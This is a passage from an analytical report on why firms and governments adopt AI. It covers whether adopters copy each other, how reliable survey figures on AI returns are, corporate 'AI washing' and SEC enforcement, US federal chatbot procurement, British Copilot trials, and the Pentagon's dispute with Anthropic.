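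The matching covered sector, size, innovation and management practices, among other things. Well-managed firms may be more productive with or without AI, so some of the productivity gains attributed to AI could come from good management. The method also works only if similar firms on two continents adopt AI at similar rates. To the extent that they do, shared circumstances explain some of the adoption that might otherwise look like copying.

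Most adopters have spent very little on AI, so adopting it without evidence doesn't show that they were careless. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026 and the median large firm $300,000, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. A firm can cancel a subscription within a year. At that price, a firm without evidence may be buying the tool because that is the cheapest way to find out whether it works. The lack of evidence is harder to excuse in the roughly 30% of large firms that planned to spend more than a million dollars.

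### The claim that 95% of organizations saw no return

*The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Challapally and colleagues for the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, which is the best-known figure about returns. *The Copycat Economy*, an essay in the technology and society newsletter Untangled, cites the figure and argues that firms adopted generative AI "because everyone else was adopting it".

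Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. The 95% figure appears to come from their findings on tools built for a specific task. About 60% of organizations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had one in successful use. The 95% therefore includes many organizations that had never piloted one. Among those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, which is a respectable rate for new business software. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 40% of organizations reported successful use.

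The definition of success was demanding and subjective. Users or executives had to describe a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers didn't check their accounts against company financial records. If the percentages refer to the 52 organizations interviewed, the successful 5% is two or three organizations. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended systems that remember and learn to get better results.

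The share of companies that benefit from AI varies widely with how benefit is defined. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey report in which about 90% of companies had invested in AI and fewer than 40% reported measurable gains. That is a minority, but it could be several times the share in the MIT report. Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 respondents a plain question about productivity, so their survey better supports the view that most firms had seen little benefit by the end of 2025.

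Even if the 95% figure were accurate, it would not show that firms had copied each other, because a firm can investigate a product carefully, buy it for good reasons and still be disappointed. *The Copycat Economy* also fits poorly with what executives believed. If firms bought AI because they thought everyone else had it, they should have overestimated how many rivals had it, yet the executives in the European survey thought about one similar firm in six had invested. They may have felt pressure from other sources, such as news about large technology companies, but few can have thought they were the last in their industry without AI.

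### Orders to use AI

Some employers require their staff to use the AI they buy. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in a memo that using AI was now a basic expectation. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Lütke justified these rules by pointing to what some colleagues had already achieved with the tools.

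Ordering employees to use AI can be reasonable. If a tool becomes useful only after weeks of practice, employees with deadlines may never start, even though the company would gain if they all did. But an order also makes usage a poor measure of the tool's value. An employee whose review depends on using AI has a reason to use it for tasks where it doesn't help, and the company's usage statistics will then make the rollout look successful. Managers who issued the order because other companies had done so would see little in those statistics to suggest they were wrong.

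This complicates some otherwise good evidence against ceremonial adoption. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for OpenAI, studied records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organizations. The amount of text it generated for customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold for organizations that had bought it by June 2025.

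If companies had bought ChatGPT Enterprise only to be seen to have it, use would probably have stayed flat after the purchase. Use grew, so many of these customers probably didn't buy it only for appearances, even if some of the growth came from longer answers and from employees who were told to use it. The growth is weaker evidence about companies in general, because the American public companies that bought the product were larger and spent more on research than those that did not.

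### Too little adoption, or gains that come late

The experiments also support the conclusion that if AI is worth having and firms underestimate how many of their rivals have it, they will invest too little. This is the opposite of the usual worry about herding. Baumann et al. and Cullen et al. both suggest that governments could correct this cheaply by publicizing adoption rates. A firm that now assumes AI is not for firms like itself might then seriously consider it.

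Whether the campaign would help depends on what the early adopters knew. Firms that see only an adoption rate learn what others decided but not what resulted, which is how an information cascade begins. An Austrian executive who hears that 48% of firms have invested may reasonably infer that those firms found AI worthwhile. If most of them have seen no effect on productivity so far, as executives reported in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, the campaign would spread a belief that the adopters' experience does not yet support. Publishing measured results alongside adoption rates would avoid this. The German experiment suggests that firms would pay attention to such results, since executives there changed their minds about AI's productivity and some of their firms acted on their new views.

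The missing gains may also come later. Fortune compares the present with the 1980s, when companies bought computers for years before economists could find any benefit. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Baslandze and colleagues think AI is following a similar pattern, because firms are still spending time on experiments and training that have yet to bring in revenue. The gains executives reported for 2025 closely match those implied by their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026, as one would expect if revenue lags by about a year.

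However, optimism would produce the same match, since all the figures come from the same executives. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues also expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, though most had seen no effect in the previous three. The American forecast is easier to check. Executives in the study by Baslandze and colleagues expected an average gain of 1.8% in 2026, three times the gain in 2025, and company accounts for 2026 should begin to show whether companies earned the expected revenue.

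## AI adoption as a signal to investors

A company's AI projects can raise its share price before they bring in any revenue, if investors see them as a sign of good management. The more easily a badly run company could start the same projects, the less reliable that sign is.

A signal is an action that informs outsiders about a hidden quality because it is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality. The economist Michael Spence explained this in 1973 using job applicants, whose education can show employers their ability. Suppose some companies can use AI well and others can't, and investors can't tell which are which. A company gains 10 if investors believe it can use AI well. The table compares three things a company might do to convince them.

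| Action | Cost to a capable company | Cost to any other company | Gain after costs, if investors believe it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an AI team | 4 | 12 | Capable: 6. Other: −2 | Capable companies only |
| Say that AI is central to its strategy | 1 | 1 | Capable: 9. Other: 9 | Everyone |
| Say so, where a false claim brings an average penalty of 10 | 1 | 11 | Capable: 9. Other: −1 | Capable companies only |

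Only capable companies profit from building an AI team, so investors can tell which companies are capable by seeing which ones build one. A statement about AI costs every company 1, so they all make it and investors learn nothing. If half of all companies are capable, investors who understand this will value each company at the average, 5. After paying for the statement, each company is left with 4, instead of the 5 it would have if they had all kept quiet. Yet no company can safely stop, because investors might take its silence as a sign that it isn't capable. Companies then make the statement for legitimacy, because all it does is make them look normal.

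A signal works only if it costs more for companies that lack the quality it signals, and if the reward is too small to tempt them to pay that cost. Suppose an AI team costs these companies 12. If an AI boom raises the reward from 10 to 15, some of them will build a team for show. More will follow until one team in five belongs to a company that can't use it well. At that point investors will pay only 12 for signs of a team, and the remaining companies will stay out. Booms therefore make even expensive signals less reliable. An AI team or a safety policy can also work as a signal without being useful, because the signal depends only on who can afford it.

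### What companies said and whom they hired

AI washing is when an organization claims more AI use or investment than it has. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) looked for it by comparing what American public companies told investors about AI with the people they employed. The study covered 721 non-technology companies from 2016 to mid-2024, all of which had mentioned AI to investors at least once.

Li measured "AI talk" by using ChatGPT to find statements about current internal AI investment in managers' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls. "AI walk" was the share of a company's jobs whose descriptions in employees' résumés mentioned AI. Companies with more AI walk later filed more AI patents, and more valuable ones, while companies with more AI talk did not. This suggests that AI walk reflects real investment.

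Companies that talked more about AI also tended to employ more AI staff, largely because big, well-funded companies do both. But when Li followed the same company over time, an increase in talk did not predict more AI staff at any point in the next two years, although it had before 2019. Talk seems to have become uninformative as AI became fashionable, as one would expect if companies gained more from talking about AI and found it no harder to do.

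Some companies that talk about AI more than they hire for it may still be carrying out their plans. Li excluded statements about AI that a company bought from others or developed with them, but a company could also retrain engineers without changing their job descriptions. It would look the same in the data as a company that did nothing.

Investors rewarded talk about AI at first. Each standard deviation of extra talk was associated with a share return about 0.25% higher over the three days around an earnings announcement. (A standard deviation is a typical difference from the average.) Extra AI hiring, though a more expensive signal, had no such immediate effect, perhaps because investors can hear a call at once but would have to go through thousands of résumés to see the hiring.

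Over a longer period, the pattern reversed. Li classed talk as empty if the company had no AI jobs in the following four quarters. Investors did not clearly distinguish empty talk from other talk in the first three days, but after 360 trading days, each standard deviation of empty talk was associated with a return about 1.2% lower. In a later poster version of *AI Washing*, Li reported that the gains from talk in general reversed within a year, to a loss of 1.9%, while each standard deviation of hiring was associated with a gain of 9.3%, compared with roughly 25% in the earlier draft. Because the estimates changed so much between versions, the direction of the effects is more credible than their size.

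Two further comparisons suggest that managers talk about AI to raise the share price. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than those whose chief executives had the least to gain, but their hiring rose hardly any faster. Companies also talked much more about AI on calls in the week before they sold new shares, again without more hiring. Investors rewarded AI talk on those calls about seven times as much as at other times.

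### Pressure from rivals

News about rivals raised firms' planned spending on AI in the European experiment by Baumann and colleagues, and competition may increase their claims about AI even more. But it could also reduce those claims, because a company that describes its AI projects gives useful information to its rivals. The company might therefore disclose less AI work than it does, a practice called AI hushing. In *Caught up in the AI rat race*, Ju (2025) tested which effect was stronger.

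Ju measured the pressure on a company by adding up its rivals' research spending over the previous five years, giving more weight to rivals with similar products, and dividing the total by the company's own spending. Ju then ranked each company against its peers by tenths, once for how much it wrote or said about AI investments it had already made and once for the share of its staff with AI skills. A company in the eighth tenth for disclosure and the third for staff would have a gap of five, which Ju counted as AI washing.

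A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure widened the gap by 0.78 of a rank, or about 15% of the gap's standard deviation. Companies under pressure employed more AI staff, but their claims grew faster. Ju also found that shareholder lawsuits over AI washing were concentrated among companies with large gaps, which suggests the measure captures claims that investors considered false.

A company that does little research will score high on the pressure measure whatever its rivals do, and it will probably also have few AI staff, which widens the gap. To get around this problem, Ju used US states' tax credits for research. A credit in another state can lead a company's rivals to spend more without directly changing what the company itself spends. Pressure from this source also widened the gap, so the result probably isn't just due to how Ju defined pressure.

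Ju's *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?* (2026) used AI breakthroughs as a second natural experiment and reached the same conclusion. The effect was stronger where managers had reason to avoid looking technologically behind, which fits a search for legitimacy, and where they wanted to signal that they were competitive. It was weaker where companies had more to fear from revealing their plans. Companies that overstated their AI investment attracted more capital than their peers but did not perform better or produce more AI innovations.

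### Share prices and loans in China

Researchers have found similar patterns in China. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied about 2,300 listed companies outside finance and information technology from 2018 to mid-2025. They counted AI terms in company reports and used an AI model to judge whether the accompanying charts and images had substance. Charts with performance figures that matched the text counted as substance, and stock images beside grand claims counted as exaggeration.

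After the claims, the share prices of companies that exaggerated most did unusually well for three to six months and unusually badly over six to twelve months. Long-term investors, such as social security funds and large mutual funds, reduced their holdings in these companies, and those that made more company visits sold more. Wen and Guo measured real investment by patents, by software and similar assets, and by the pay of technical staff. Much of this is spending on technology in general, so their comparison of claims with action is less precise than Li's.

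Lenders also seem to have rewarded AI claims for a time. In *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used each company's AI patents to predict how much it would write about AI, and treated anything above that as AI washing. They cite Liu and Li's finding that AI-washing companies got bank loans more easily, and themselves found that these companies paid less to borrow until 2021, when the Chinese government's new Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority.

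After the plan, borrowing costs rose by 0.125 to 0.193 percentage points more for companies that had overstated their AI than for other companies. This was a noticeable increase, since the average cost of debt in the sample was only 1.69%. Companies that overstated their AI had paid less than others before the plan, and the increase removed most of that discount. They still paid slightly less on average after 2021, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

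Xu and colleagues suggest that the plan gave lenders a reason to check AI claims against patent records. Regulators' actions did not explain the change, since violations and official inquiries raised borrowing costs no more for AI washers than for other companies. Analysts' attention made the increase larger, while being close to banks made it smaller, possibly because lenders there relied on personal relationships instead of checking. A company that used AI well but had no reason to patent anything would also have counted as an AI washer, so some companies may have deserved the discount they lost.

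### Admiration without better performance

Companies gained from fashionable practices long before AI. In the early 1990s, many large American companies adopted total quality management, a set of methods for reducing defects and improving work, along with self-managed teams and programmes to give workers more say. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) examined how these techniques affected 100 of the largest US industrial companies.

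Staw and Epstein measured each company's association with the techniques in three ways. The first two used the number of press articles that mentioned the company together with quality, teams or worker empowerment, one relative to the company's size and the other relative to its total press coverage. The third was whether the company had actually put total quality management into practice, which other researchers had established by interviewing managers. By this measure, 36 of the 100 companies had done so.

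None of the three measures predicted improved profitability over the following three to five years. Yet companies associated with the techniques rose in *Fortune* magazine's annual survey of the most admired companies, in which executives, directors and financial analysts rate companies in industries they know. Raters also considered these companies more innovative and better managed. The effect remained when Staw and Epstein compared companies of similar size, profitability and earlier reputation. Press coverage improved a company's reputation beyond what it gained by carrying out total quality management.

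Chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose more at companies that the press linked with the techniques, but their long-term pay, such as share options, did not. Boards may have taken the use of a fashionable technique as evidence that the chief executive was modern and competent. Alternatively, chief executives who were good at publicity may have won over both journalists and boards.

Staw and Epstein found that admiration and pay rose without any visible improvement in profits to justify them, but this doesn't show that the techniques were useless. For companies that had carried out total quality management, the estimated change in profitability was slightly positive, and with only 100 companies, the margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial gain.

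A later study by Wang found the same effect on reputation for information technology, using data on 109 large companies and eight fashionable technologies of the 1990s and early 2000s, such as data warehouses and e-commerce. Wang reports in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* that companies' reputations improved the year after the press mentioned them alongside a technology that was growing in popularity, even if they had not invested in it.

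### Penalties for false claims

Even a statement that is easy to make could become a reliable signal if false claims were punished heavily and often enough, as in the last row of the table of costs. In that example, a company without the capability gains 9 from a false claim that investors believe, so the average penalty across all false claims, caught or not, has to exceed 9. If regulators catch one false claim in twenty, each penalty must be more than 180.

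The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases over AI washing in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, Delphia said it used AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms settled for a total of $400,000, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

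Later cases involved more money and more serious accusations. In June 2024 the SEC sued the founder of an AI hiring company for allegedly exaggerating what its AI could do and falsifying bank statements and customer testimonials (Law360, *SEC Says Founder Of AI Hiring Company Lied To Investors About Capabilities*, 2024). In April 2025 it charged the founder of the startup Nate with raising over $42 million through false statements about the company's use of AI (SEC, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025).

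In several 2026 cases, AI was mainly the selling point for an older kind of fraud. Federal prosecutors charged executives of iLearning, a company that sold AI training software, with inventing customers and revenue. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as conventional accounting and securities fraud. In August the SEC settled with GenesisAI, a startup that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the company misstated its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, and accuses it of negligence rather than deliberate deceit. Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) reports an SEC suit over a crypto platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people by selling AI trading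 signals that did not exist.

These defendants were mostly startups, small advisers and alleged swindlers. The companies in Li's study were established businesses whose managers spoke about AI in general terms. Such statements are harder to punish, because a manufacturer that tells investors it is "investing in AI" has probably bought something that fits the description. In June 2024 SEC staff advised companies to have a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, and in December 2025 an advisory committee proposed that companies define what they mean by AI. Neither the advice nor the proposal is binding, according to EconoTimes.

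The SEC has also been bringing fewer cases of all kinds. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 583 enforcement actions in the 2024 financial year, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the agency has lost hundreds of enforcement staff over the past two years. WilmerHale warns companies not to conclude that the risk has fallen, because the SEC's leaders want a more active division and expect AI to help it find suspicious cases sooner. In October 2026, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors (Prentice, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026). Private lawsuits add to the risk, but for a large company that exaggerates in vague terms, a fall in its share price is probably the more likely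 consequence.

### How far investors learn

American and Chinese share prices reversed and Chinese lenders withdrew their discount, which suggests that investors and lenders learn which claims were empty. This limits how much a company can gain from such claims. If so, any goodwill a company gains from AI washing disappears within about a year.

The American reversal may also have another cause. Li identified empty talk by what companies did later, so a company's sincere talk could look empty if its business deteriorated and it cancelled its AI hiring, just as its share price fell for other reasons. However, Li found that mutual funds specializing in AI were less likely to hold companies whose talk later proved empty, and avoided them before a full year without hiring had passed. These funds seem to have recognized weak claims early, which is hard to explain by bad luck alone.

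Investors can learn about one company without learning to distrust AI talk in general. If they came to distrust it in general, they would stop rewarding it, and the jump in share prices after an earnings call would shrink from year to year. Li's estimates are averages for 2016 to 2024, so they can't show whether this has happened. By mid-2024, the share of American public companies that mentioned AI on their calls had reached only about 20%, so a company that talked about AI was more likely trying to stand out than to fit in.

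Some people also profit when investors learn late. A company that sells new shares while the price is high keeps the money after the price falls, and the buyers bear the loss. This may be why companies talked so much more about AI just before share sales. A chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's share price can gain in the same way.

How quickly an audience learns also depends on the evidence it receives. Shareholders eventually see revenue, patents and hiring, and can compare them with what managers promised. The executives and analysts in Staw and Epstein's study could also see company profits, but they could not easily tell how much a quality programme had contributed to them. The gain in reputation was still visible after five years.

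## How governments choose AI systems and suppliers

Taxpayers have much less evidence than shareholders for judging an organization's use of AI. A tax office or foreign ministry has no sales to show whether its AI system was worth buying, and no competitors to take its customers if the system is useless. If Meyer and Rowan are right about organizations whose output is hard to judge, government bodies should often adopt AI for legitimacy.

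Officials also have personal reasons to copy other departments. Suppose an official can choose between the supplier that most departments use and a lesser-known one that would probably save money. Few people will notice the saving if the lesser-known supplier does well, but if it fails, journalists or a legislative committee will ask why the official departed from normal practice. The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model copy for the same reason, to avoid failing alone. Officials may have a stronger motive to copy than managers do, because a visible failure attracts more blame than years of moderate waste and officials rarely share in what they save.

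Central offices also make public bodies alike. When a hundred agencies fill in the same template from a budget office, they will resemble each other even if none has looked at what the others do. This pressure is coercive, though from outside it can look like imitation.

Unlike companies, government departments don't compete for customers, so they can publish the results of a trial, and not just their decision to buy, without helping a rival.

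### Posts and inventories by order

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, gave US federal agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. Its memorandum M-24-10 also required them to put safeguards around AI uses that affected people's rights or safety, and to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which President Trump had first ordered in 2020. A second memorandum that autumn covered AI purchases.

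The Trump administration replaced both memos in April 2025 with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. It wanted agencies to adopt AI faster but kept the chief AI officers and the inventories. It also told agencies to guard against depending on a single supplier.

When an agency appoints a chief AI officer under orders, we can't tell from the appointment whether it thinks it needs one. The same is true of the cities in Tolbert and Zucker's study that acted under a state mandate. The posts survived a change of administration that reversed much other AI policy. Both administrations may have come to see a chief AI officer as a normal part of a well-run agency, or each may have wanted someone in every agency to carry out its orders.

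The inventories make AI use visible to outsiders, which should discourage agencies from claiming systems they don't have. But they show little about results, so an agency with a hundred entries will look more advanced than one with ten, even if the ten work better.

### Chatbots for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for the federal government, made it very cheap to add to those lists. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that GSA first opened a governmentwide contract to the three companies. GSA (2025) then announced that any agency could have ChatGPT for $1 through a programme called OneGov. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic offered Claude on similar terms the same month. Google undercut both at $0.47 per agency, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal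 with Google to use AI platform*.

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. The price had fallen to almost nothing for every agency at once, which explains adoption on this scale more simply than imitation does.

Agencies had limited evidence when they ordered. GSA said it had assessed the three companies' models for performance and security, which would help an agency rule out a bad product but not determine whether a chatbot would speed up its own work. In a Nextgov/FCW report carried by Briefly's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said many of the buyers had had only "early, light contact" with the technology. He said the deals suited agencies that wanted to experiment on low-risk tasks.

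Buying on those terms is defensible, because an agency can learn more from using a tool for a year than from reading the supplier's brochure. But the agency gets evidence only if someone measures the results, and meanwhile its staff get used to the tool. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the nominal price makes such a deal seem low-risk, while "operational dependency, and reduced negotiating leverage, arrive later".

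GSA said in September 2026 that its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which works out at $400 in savings per employee. A discount saves money only where the buyer would otherwise have paid full price. Few agencies would probably have bought a chatbot for every employee at that price, so much of the $1.4 billion may be money they would never have spent.

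The near-free offers are now giving way to discounted prices based on use. From October 2026, OpenAI charges agencies by the amount of text its models process, at half the usual rate and with no minimum order. Anthropic followed with a 40% discount on the same kind of pricing (FedScoop, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its existing deal for a second time in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

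The price change offers a test of why agencies adopted the tools. If agencies ordered chatbots mainly because they were almost free, use should fall now that each query costs money. If use holds up, the tools may be worth paying for, or staff may have come to depend on them. Agencies that only want to be seen using AI can now keep their contracts and pay nothing as long as they don't use the tools. Spending therefore measures adoption better than the number of agencies with a contract.

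### How the choice of supplier narrowed

Several decisions had reduced the number of suppliers before most agencies compared any chatbots. Agencies can buy quickly from companies on GSA's schedule of pre-approved vendors, but buying from other companies may require a long separate procurement. Security rules limit the choice further. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, lets agencies reuse one security review of a cloud service. When GSA (2025) announced the Gemini deal, Google's cloud products already had authorization at FedRAMP's High level.

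Reusing a security review is sensible, since a hundred agencies would learn little by repeating the same checks. But reuse favours suppliers that other agencies have already accepted, so agencies will tend to choose the same companies even if they aren't imitating each other. The authorization is evidence about the product's security, not its usefulness.

Contract terms can exclude some AI products. In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected that it might shut out open-source AI, and they disputed the clause's "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

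An agency's past choice of AI system can limit its later options more than anything else. The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer. In October 2026, shortly before the offer ended, the department announced that it would buy Claude without open competition while it prepared a competitive purchase. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), the department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis.

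Tillipman pointed out that these are fairly general chatbot services and called the department's reasoning questionable. The department may well be right that switching twice within a year would disrupt its work. But it justified the purchase by the need to continue a deployment that had begun as a cheap way to try the product, not by comparing Claude with its competitors.

### Two British evaluations of one trial

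The British government measured more before deciding. From October to December 2024, the Government Digital Service (GDS), its central technology office, gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in twelve organizations. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. The best-known result, from GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), was that users saved 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

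That figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Participants chose a range for the time they saved on an average day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. GDS took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. It had 7,115 replies, or 36% of the licences. People who found Copilot useful were probably more likely to reply, since only 2% of respondents had never used it, while about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average would have been about nine minutes. The true figure is probably between the two, if people can estimate their own savings at all.

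The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences and ran its own evaluation (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). About 70% of its licences went to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. For one week, licence holders kept a diary of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

DBT then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person did not use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because Copilot was available. For example, half an hour spent generating a picture for a slide that would otherwise have had none counted as a saving of minus half an hour. The table shows how much this changed the average savings.

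| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, after deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarizing research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The deductions may go too far, because they count every extra task as worthless. A summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up can still be useful. Even after the deductions, the savings are substantial. Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it gives about two hours a week for each of the 300 diaries, or roughly 24 minutes per working day, which is very close to the GDS figure.

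The two studies therefore agree fairly well on how much time users thought they saved. They reached different conclusions mainly because DBT also looked for evidence beyond the users' own estimates. It interviewed six colleagues without Copilot, who had not noticed any improvement in productivity among those who had it. It also watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarized reports in under 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without, and their summaries were better. They made presentations faster but much less accurately, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. With so few people, differences in skill could account for some of these results.

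DBT concluded that it had no robust evidence that time savings were leading to higher productivity, which does not mean that productivity failed to improve. DBT wrote that the question "was not a key aim of the evaluation" and that it had collected little data on it, and six interviews could easily miss a modest gain. Some users said they spent the time they saved on more strategic work, and others on training or a walk at lunchtime. Saving 26 minutes a day could therefore lead to a large gain in output or to none.

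Later trials used stronger methods and found smaller savings. DWP (2026), an evaluation by the Department for Work and Pensions, compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The users were still mostly volunteers or people nominated by colleagues, and they estimated their own savings. The tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 licences at random and adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey. It estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week, or 12 a day, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. The departments employ different kinds of staff, so better methods may not explain the whole decline, but the 26-minute figure is probably too high for a typical civil servant.

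Ministers relied on the first figure. In June 2025 the government told Parliament that the trial's methodology was "robust" (UK Parliament, 2025), although GDS had warned readers to consider other research on the value of self-reported savings. When HMRC began a wider roll-out of Copilot, Computer Weekly reported it alongside the trial's finding that users saved nearly two weeks each per year. HMRC had taken part in the trial, so it was acting on some experience of its own as well as the government-wide figure.

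None of these evaluations compared Copilot with another company's assistant. Copilot works inside the Microsoft programs the departments already used, with the same access permissions, so it was the easiest product to try. The evaluations help a department decide whether to have an AI assistant, but they can't show that Microsoft's is the best one to buy. They may not even justify the paid version, because the Department for Work and Pensions' trial compared it with having no licence, and the department then gave all its staff a free version with fewer features in April 2025.

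### Evidence of copying between public bodies

Direct evidence that organizations copy each other's AI choices is thinner for public bodies than for companies. The British evaluations describe copying among colleagues, which explains little about why one department follows another. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions often took up Copilot after seeing a colleague demonstrate it, and staff at DBT seemed less inclined to use it if their managers were hesitant. A demonstration also shows staff what a tool can do, so even these cases mix imitation with evidence.

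The best comparable research is on policies other than AI. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), studied how restrictions on smoking spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found separate evidence of learning from earlier adopters, economic competition with nearby cities, coercion by state governments, and imitation, which they measured by whether a city followed its nearest larger neighbour. Imitation faded sooner than the others, and large cities relied on it less than small ones, perhaps because they had more staff to study a policy themselves.

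If AI spreads the way smoking bans did, small councils and agencies should be the most likely to copy a prominent neighbour, mostly in the first few years. But a city could pass a smoking ban without waiting for a supplier, whereas a vendor's discount or a new feature in existing software can reach hundreds of public bodies in the same month, so they may adopt AI at the same time without copying each other. An experiment like the European one by Baumann and colleagues, with councils or agencies in place of firms, could separate imitation from these shared causes.

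### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Imitation explains little about some supplier choices, because someone with authority makes them for everyone else. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Trump administration also imposed a governmentwide ban, and the Food and Drug Administration began moving its internal chatbot from Claude to Gemini.

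The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. A commander who relies on a model during an operation has good reason to worry that the supplier could change or restrict it, whatever the supplier intends. In September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says the decision rests on a broad reading of supply-chain law and could make contractors more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon.

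Anthropic maintains that the government punished it for its views. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California agreed in August about a parallel designation under a different law, ruling it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Most developers can alter their models after selling access to them, which also makes it harder to see why that ability alone should disqualify one company. The government can reply that it was Anthropic that had asked for limits on military use. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling upholding the designation still stood in mid-November.

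Neither side's argument depends on how well Claude performs or on what other armed forces buy. The decision still affects other buyers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that stops using them to keep its Pentagon work is yielding to coercive pressure, so its choice isn't evidence that it found a better model.

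That pressure has been uneven. Within about a month of the appeals ruling, GSA agreed its new discount with Anthropic, and the health department announced that it planned to keep buying Claude. Civilian agencies with their own reasons to use Claude evidently did not treat the Pentagon's judgement as binding.

### National AI safety institutes

Governments also appear to have copied one another in setting up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and develop methods for testing them. Britain and the United States both announced institutes in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within the year. In November 2024 the institutes and several governments that had no institute launched an international network.

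The followers moved so quickly that they are unlikely to have acted on evidence of results. When Japan opened its institute, the British one was little more than three months old and had hardly begun to report on its tests. But a government could have had good reasons to act before any results existed. Models were improving fast, few states had staff who could test them, and an institute gave a country somebody to send to technical meetings. Governments also agreed on common plans at the summits, so some of the resemblance came from coordination rather than imitation.

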